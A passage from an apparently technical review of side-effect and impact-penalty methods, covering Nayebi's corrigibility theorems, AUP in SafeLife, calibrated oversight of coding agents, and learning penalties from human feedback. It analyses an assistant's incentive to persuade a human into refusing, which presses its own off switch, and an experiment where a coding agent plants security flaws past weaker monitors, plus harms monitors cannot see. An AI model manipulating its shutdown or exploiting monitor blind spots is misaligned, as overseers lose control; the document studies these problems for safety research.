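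This fault differs from the penalty on learning that appears when an agent computes Q-values from beliefs. Under Nayebi's formula, the only learning that adds to the penalty is what the assistant learns from the human. Looking into a box adds nothing, because $b'$ is a prediction the assistant makes before its next observation. A designer could correct this by averaging $b'$ over the possible replies before comparing it with $b$. The penalty would then be 0 with the careful human and stay at 0.1 with the human who always approves.

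### Approved actions that change something

The proof of Theorem 1 has a gap. It starts with an assistant that asks for permission and tells the truth but sometimes has a penalty above 0. It then keeps the proposed action the same, replaces the assistant's message with the true message that has the least impact, and assumes the penalty is now 0. Nothing in the definitions ensures that a true message with a penalty of 0 exists for that action.

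Suppose the assistant that makes an omelette has "eggs intact" as its only auxiliary, and the human approves every request. The best the assistant can do is ask. The human says ON, the eggs break, and the penalty is 1, whatever the message was. By Nayebi's definition, this assistant fails every time, although it has made no error. Theorem 1 therefore needs the extra assumption that some true message always leads to a penalty of 0. The error bounds need it too, because without it they would put this assistant's probability of failure at 0.

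If the human's reply depends on the message, the assistant has a reason to talk the human out of the omelette. Suppose the omelette is worth 1 and no omelette is worth 0. With the example weights, the assistant's total is 20 + 8 − 4 + 1 = 25 if the human approves and 20 + 8 = 28 if the human refuses. Refusal also scores higher with other weights that meet the third condition, which is designed to make any penalty outweigh any gain from the task.

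The assistant could reasonably warn the human that the eggs will break. But it would score higher if the human refused, even if the human already knew about the eggs and still wanted breakfast. In this game a refusal also switches the assistant off, and one of the corrigibility criteria Nayebi adopts is that an agent must not try to get its own off switch pressed. Nayebi argues that truthfulness removes the incentive to obtain a shutdown for false reasons, but the incentive to obtain one for true reasons remains.

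The revision's off-switch auxiliary is meant to penalize any change in the probability that someone presses the switch. But as written, it takes the maximum over everything the environment could do, so it measures whether people can press the switch, which a persuasive message doesn't change. An auxiliary that penalized the shutdown itself would remove the incentive, but the penalty would then be above 0 after either reply, whatever the message.

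In the longer game, the assistant can choose what to propose, so it could avoid the penalty by asking for permission to do nothing. This would satisfy the theorem, but no omelette would be made. A tolerance would allow small effects, but in this example it would have to be 1, the largest possible penalty.

The strict standard has an advantage in the dark corridor. Any chance of a vase makes the penalty for an approved swing greater than 0. If $\alpha_4$ is large enough, the robot will prefer a harmless proposal whenever it has one. But it will also refuse to swing in a corridor that is almost certainly empty.

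### Natural change and the revised baseline

The 2025 version defines doing nothing as an action that leaves the world unchanged, so $b$ is the baseline. Like the starting-state baseline, this gives the assistant a reason to interfere. Suppose the assistant asks the person whether to take the sushi off the belt, and the auxiliary is "sushi uneaten". The penalty is 1 if the person refuses and eats the sushi but 0 if the person agrees, so the assistant has a reason to argue for taking the sushi.

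The revised version corrects this. It replaces $b$ in the penalty with

$$b_\varnothing(S') = \sum_{S} P_\varnothing(S' \mid S)\,b(S)$$

where $P_\varnothing$ gives the probabilities of the next state if the assistant does nothing and everything else continues as usual. The baseline now also predicts that the person will eat the sushi, so the penalty after a refusal is 0. Someone has to supply $P_\varnothing$, and Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate it.

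The revision also repairs the definition of a working off switch. In the 2025 version, the switch works in a state if a refusal there leads to one of the "off" states. But that version defines the "off" states to include every state that follows a refusal, so the switch always counts as working, even if the assistant has cut its wires, and the second objective is always 0. The revised version defines the "off" states as those in which the agent is actually off.

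### Use in language models

In the 2025 version, Nayebi suggests how a developer could approximate each objective in a language model. For impact, the developer would measure distances in latent space, meaning between the patterns of numbers that the model computes internally. This takes a single run of the network. Nayebi writes that this works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), but reports no experiment and cites none for the impact penalty.

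That length is one of the stated limitations, since agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data. The weights are also fixed, and Nayebi would like a method that automatically widens the gaps between them when the assistant is more uncertain or $\gamma$ is close to 1. Work is ongoing to extend the penalty to robot control and code generation, which have too many possible actions to list.

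The revision leaves out the suggestions for language models and describes the results as independent of architecture and not a ready-made solution for current models. It identifies learning the five objectives in practice as the next step. It also contains no experiment, and neither do the slides from Nayebi's January 2026 talk. A small distance in latent space would satisfy the theorems only if it matched the change in the expected auxiliary scores to within the allowed error, and Nayebi does not show that it does.

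## Can learned representations or human feedback replace access to the state?

Nayebi suggested measuring impact as a distance between patterns inside a language model, but did not test the idea. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* had tested a related idea in 2020, in a game. A neural network compressed each game image into a single number, and AUP penalized the agent for changing how high it could drive that number. Other researchers have asked people to tell the agent about side effects that its model leaves out. Neither approach needs a complete list of states. Both have more difficulty with damage that the agent cannot see, though human feedback can help.

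### AUP in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the SafeLife game as a test for side effects. The game follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. The agent walks around the board and can create or destroy living cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing, but many are fragile, and disturbing one cell can set off a long chain of changes.

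The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those the board would have contained if the agent had done nothing. Some patterns oscillate or change at random, so Wainwright and Eckersley run both boards for another 1,000 steps and compare the averages. The comparison requires access to the whole board and a perfect simulation. They allow both for scoring an agent but not for training it, because an agent trained on the score might learn only to pass the test.

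The AUP agent sees a 25-by-25-cell window centred on itself. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* does not give the size of its boards, but Wainwright and Eckersley's benchmark boards are 26 by 26 cells, with edges that wrap around. On a board of that size, the window would leave out one row and one column, or 51 of 676 cells. The AUP paper treats what the agent sees as the state and notes that AUP had not yet been evaluated in partially observable domains.

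In the 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues could assign a random reward to every state. SafeLife has billions of states, so the 2020 paper gets its auxiliary reward from an encoder:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and stores the images.
2. A pair of networks trains on these images. The encoder turns an image into one number, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. The encoder's output becomes the auxiliary reward.
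3. Another network spends a million steps learning the Q-values for that reward.
4. The agent learns its task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, whose weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chooses what the encoder's number represents. The paper compares this AUP agent with four others. Two have no penalty and use the standard learning algorithms PPO and DQN. The third is a version of AUP that replaces the encoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels, and the fourth is penalized for every cell that differs from its starting value. AUP trains with PPO, so the PPO agent is the fairest comparison.

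| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward | Agent with the starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | above PPO | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | below PPO | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar to PPO | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
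| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO | usually no reward at all |

The starting-state penalty does well on side effects in the first three tasks because those boards are static, so the agent causes any change. On boards where new cells appear at random, the penalty leads to interference. Wainwright and Eckersley found that an agent with such a penalty would destroy the sources of new cells to keep the board as it was.

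The random weighted sum halved side effects in the last task but helped little elsewhere, so the encoder seems to matter. It is less clear why one auxiliary reward is enough. The paper suggests that destroying patterns lowers the agent's prospects for many goals at once, but if so, four or eight rewards should work at least as well as one, and they worked worse. Encoders with more outputs also tended to do worse, perhaps because their Q-values were harder to learn. Raising the final penalty weight well above 0.5 made the agent stop moving.

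These results show that AUP can work without a list of states or a hand-picked goal. They provide little evidence about hidden damage, because the encoder gives the same number to any two states that produce the same image. The Q-network also receives only the current image, so for a robot in the dark corridor, the network would learn Q-values averaged over the corridors the robot had trained in. If a lamp at the far end later shows whether there is a vase, swinging lowers the average and the robot gets a small penalty. If no later image depends on the vase, the penalty is 0.

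The paper warns that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary Q-values do not reflect. Researchers could test this directly in SafeLife by shrinking the agent's window to a few cells while still scoring the whole board.

### Overseers and a target rate of harm

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses scores from overseers in place of AUP's Q-values. The agent proposes several actions with a utility $U$ for each, and the method picks the one that maximizes

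$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious default. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises after an observed harm and falls otherwise. The paper proves that the average harm after $t+1$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate, $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight so large that the agent always picks the default. The second term shrinks to 0 over time. The bound requires no assumption about how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

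The main experiment uses 300 real software issues. For each issue, a coding agent writes a minimal patch, a more careful one and a thorough one. The minimal patch serves as the default. Half the time, the experimenters secretly instruct the agent to put a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten weaker models then review each patch, each seeing only four random files from the project.

The paper does not make the comparison in the table's last column. That column gives the expected share of issues solved by ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the thorough and the minimal patch, with the thorough one chosen just often enough to get the same rate of flawed patches.

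| Target rate | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method keeps the rate of flawed patches close to the target or below it. But the overseers' judgement adds at most about one percentage point to the share of issues solved, which is three or four issues out of 300. Most of the safety comes from adjusting $\lambda_t$, which requires someone to find out afterwards whether the chosen patch was flawed.

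The paper also tests the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of ethical choices. With a target of 10%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game and from 30.0% to 8.2% in the other. The agent kept 91% of its reward in the first game and 76% in the second. A language model labelled the violations, so these rates cover only those it detected.

### Does the guarantee cover effects that the overseers cannot see?

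Human feedback can replace access to the state if somebody else observes the harm and the overseers score the harmful action at least slightly differently from the default. The proof assumes that every action other than the default has a penalty above 0. Suppose the overseers see only the robot's camera images and give a swing in the dark the same score as waiting. The penalty for swinging is then $\lambda_t \times 0$, which stays at 0 however large $\lambda_t$ becomes. Each report of a broken vase raises $\lambda_t$ and makes the robot more reluctant to take other actions that the overseers score differently from waiting, but it can keep swinging.

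A tiny difference in the scores is enough for the proof, but it may not help for a long time. If swinging is worth 1 more than waiting and the scores differ by 0.01 in total, $\lambda_t$ has to reach 100 before the robot stops swinging. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each broken vase adds 0.09, so a robot that breaks a vase with every swing would break more than 1,100 vases first.

Late discovery is less of a problem. If every harm is discovered within $D$ steps, the bound grows by only $D/(t+1)$. The stepwise baseline never penalizes a robot for shards it finds four steps later, whereas here the discovery raises $\lambda_t$. But $\lambda_t$ rises for every action, not just for swinging in the dark.

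The guarantee covers only reported harms. If people notice each broken vase with probability one half, a target of 5% allows a true rate of up to 10%, and if they notice none, the guarantee does not limit the true rate at all. The paper's extension to noisy reports does not solve this, because it assumes that errors cancel out on average, while overlooked damage always makes the agent look safer than it is.

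### Learning from feedback

People can sometimes see side effects that the agent cannot. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey, distinguishes observing a side effect from knowing that it is unwanted. A robot may see the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. The survey adds that if a person provides feedback, the robot may not have to see the side effect, as long as it can observe the conditions that lead to it.

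Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) turned this into a method in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. In their example, a robot has to push a box across a room as fast as possible. Its designers left the rug out of its reward, so it dirties the rug by pushing the box over it. The robot collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it has not asked about, and plans again.

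The robot still puts the task first, minimising side effects only among plans whose cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by no more than a chosen amount, called the slack. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the program removes every harmful action and calculates how much the lowest cost rises. If the quickest route takes 20 steps and the quickest route around the rug takes 23, the slack is 3. If the rug covers the whole floor, no slack is large enough, and the user has to set one. The method therefore suits minor side effects, such as a dirty rug, better than dangerous ones, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge.

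They compare several kinds of feedback, with an oracle standing in for the person:

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | states the exact penalty for a random situation and action | people rarely know exact penalties |
| Approval | accepts or rejects a random action | does not separate mild from severe effects |
| Corrections | watches the robot and replaces bad actions | takes constant attention |
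| Demonstrations | performs the task a few times | gives no information about situations the person never enters |

The robot can also explore by itself and receive penalties, preferably in a simulator. On 15-by-15 boards, corrections needed the fewest samples because each one includes an acceptable alternative. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 samples. Demonstrations did not always help, even in larger numbers, because they included too few harmful actions and no information about situations the person never entered.

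Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a penalty based on relative reachability, adapted to use the learned model of side effects. It performed poorly with that model but sometimes came close to the best possible result with a perfect one. That suggests performance was limited more by poor knowledge of the side effects than by the form of the penalty.

### When the agent's state leaves out the cause

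All these results depend on the robot having the right features. In a further experiment, the program that learned the penalty no longer received the type of floor, only whether the robot was pushing the box. The same push then got a penalty of 10 on one part of the rug and 0 on bare floor, and the robot could not tell the two apart. Learning got worse with every kind of feedback.

If a fifth of the pushes in the training data cross that part of the rug, a model that minimises its average squared error predicts a penalty of 2 for every push. Because the predicted penalty is the same on bare floor as on the rug, the robot takes the shortest route, even if it crosses the rug. In a driving version, the program received the car's speed but no information about puddles or pedestrians. An average penalty for speed would make the car slow down everywhere, if the slack allowed it. Missing information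 can therefore make an agent careless or overcautious, depending on which features remain.

The average is still useful in the dark corridor. Suppose one swing in ten breaks a vase, and a person reports a penalty of 10 each time. The robot learns an average penalty of 1 for swinging in the dark. Multiplying the true penalty by a belief of 0.1 that a vase is there would give the same number, but learning from the reports requires neither a belief nor a model of the corridor. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention this extension to situations that look alike to the agent but differ in severity, though their experiments do not develop it.

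Averaging over all the states that look the same to the robot ignores what it saw earlier. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues lists partial observability as an open problem for a related reason. An agent that is unsure of the state has to attach each piece of feedback to a belief about the state, and it may receive contradictory feedback for the same belief. How cautious the agent becomes then depends on how it combines that feedback.

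### Changing the room instead of the robot

If the robot cannot learn what causes the damage, a person can rearrange the room, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. The robot shows some examples of how it would do its task. The person estimates the damage and picks from a list the change that reduces the penalty most after subtracting the cost of the change. The robot then plans again, and the person undoes the change if it has raised the task's cost too much or has not reduced the damage.

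Suppose the robot's route crosses four cells of a ten-cell rug, with a penalty of 5 for each. With the values used in the experiments, removing the rug deducts 4 units and covering it with a protective sheet deducts 2. Either change prevents all 20 units of penalty without the robot needing any information about the rug. The sheet is better because it deducts less, leaving a net gain of 18.

In the box-pushing experiments, five examples of the robot's behaviour were enough to find a change that prevented the side effects. Learning from 500 pieces of feedback failed in the same setting, partly because the robot's state left out the relevant features. On a larger driving board, the person needed ten examples and had to consider every change on the list. Considering only four reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

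In the hidden corridor, the equivalent is to carry the vase out before the robot arrives. This takes little effort and is reliable if somebody knows about the vase. It is harder to arrange for an agent that does many different tasks, since a change that helps with one may interfere with another. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the agent repeats a single task.

### A small memory for side effects

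Some side effects depend on what the agent did earlier. A passenger may not mind if a car splashes through one puddle but object if it splashes through puddles all the way home. The car's position and speed do not show how many puddles it has already hit. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a small memory for such cases. This memory is a finite state controller, which has a handful of nodes and moves between them as things happen. Its current node summarises the past.

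The method first collects complete runs of the task, each labeled "no side effect", "mild" or "severe". It then learns a controller that predicts the label. A function supplied by the designer turns every step into a few yes-or-no facts $\sigma$, such as "driving fast" and "puddle with pedestrians nearby". The controller moves from node $u$ to node $u'$ with probability $\delta(u' \mid u, \sigma)$ and predicts the label at the end of the run. The nodes have no predefined meaning. The expectation maximization algorithm alternates between estimating which nodes each run passed through and adjusting the probabilities to fit those estimates.

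In the last step, the agent plans with the node as part of the state:

$$P(u',s' \mid u,s,a) = T(s,a,s')\,\delta(u' \mid u,\sigma)$$

This produces an ordinary MDP over pairs of nodes and states. A linear program finds the highest-reward policy that stays within the slack and keeps the expected frequency of each kind of side effect below a threshold.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 15-by-15 boards. They counted dirtying up to a quarter of the rug as a mild side effect and dirtying more as a severe one. A controller with eight nodes and 75 training runs labelled 91% of the test runs correctly, compared with 67% for one with four nodes. In the driving task, a controller with seven nodes and 300 training runs labelled 89% correctly.

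| Agent | Severe side effects, box | Severe side effects, driving |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 95% | 100% |
| Earlier method, perfect model of immediate side effects, 25% slack | 95% | 99% |
| Controller, 15% slack | no plan found | 0% |
| Controller, 20% or 25% slack | 0% | 0% |

The gap in the table exaggerates the value of memory. The earlier method, which puts the task first and uses a slack, also failed when side effects depended only on the current action, because it divides the slack among the states. With a total slack of 5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows a loss of 0.05 in each state, so the robot can never use all 5 at once to wrap the box and protect the rug, whereas the controller's agent can. An agent that wraps the box also doesn't need to count how much of the rug it has dirtied, so a rate of 0% doesn't show that the controller counts well near the limit of one quarter.

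The controller can make up for missing memory but not for missing sensors. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the designer's function can detect the puddles and pedestrians, and they leave partially observable settings to future work. Still, such a memory would help in the dark corridor if the robot had once seen it lit. Three nodes could record whether the robot saw a vase, saw no vase or has not looked. A person's labels would then teach it that swinging is harmless after seeing an empty corridor, harmful after seeing a vase and risky otherwise. A penalty learned from the current image alone would be the same in all three cases.

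### What the methods need, and what happens in new environments

| Method | What people supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AUP with an encoder | a no-op and a penalty weight | damage that never affects a later image |
| Calibrated overseers | a cautious default, a target and reports of harm | unreported harm, and actions that every overseer scores like the default |
| Learning from feedback | penalties, approvals, corrections or demonstrations | differences that the agent's features do not capture |
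| Environment shaping | a list of changes and somebody to make them | damage the person does not anticipate |
| Finite state controller | labelled runs and a list of relevant facts | causes that are not on the list |

AUP with an encoder requires the least human input, but its main results were measured on the same boards the agents trained on, usually eight at a time. Side effects tended to increase with more training boards, though AUP still caused fewer than PPO. When every episode took place on a new board, an encoder with 16 outputs greatly reduced side effects without lowering the reward, whereas the encoder with one output earned less reward as the number of boards grew.

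In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate "safe agent" in SafeLife only to avoid side effects, then penalized the main agent when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task also worked on others without further training, and the results were comparable to those of a direct penalty for side effects on 100 boards that the agents had not trained on. However, they also used those boards to pick the best version of each agent, so the results somewhat overstate how well the agents perform on new boards. The safe agent also learned from a side-effect signal that the game provides at every step, which a robot in a real building would not have.

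Penalties learned from people work in a new environment only if it resembles the old one. If half the dark corridors in a new building contain a vase, the average penalty for a swing should be 5, but a robot trained in the old building will still predict 1 until somebody corrects it. The controller has the same weakness, because Srivastava and colleagues trained and tested it on runs from the same kind of board.

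The calibrated method handles this kind of change best because it keeps adjusting after deployment. In one test, the share of thorough patches with a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80% after 100 issues and fell back after another 100. With a target of 5%, the method chose flawed patches 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8% of the time in the three periods. A rule that let the overseers vote and adjusted the passing score reached 18.2% in the middle period. The method could react quickly because it received feedback after every choice on whether the patch was flawed, which the experimenters could provide because they had planted the flaws.
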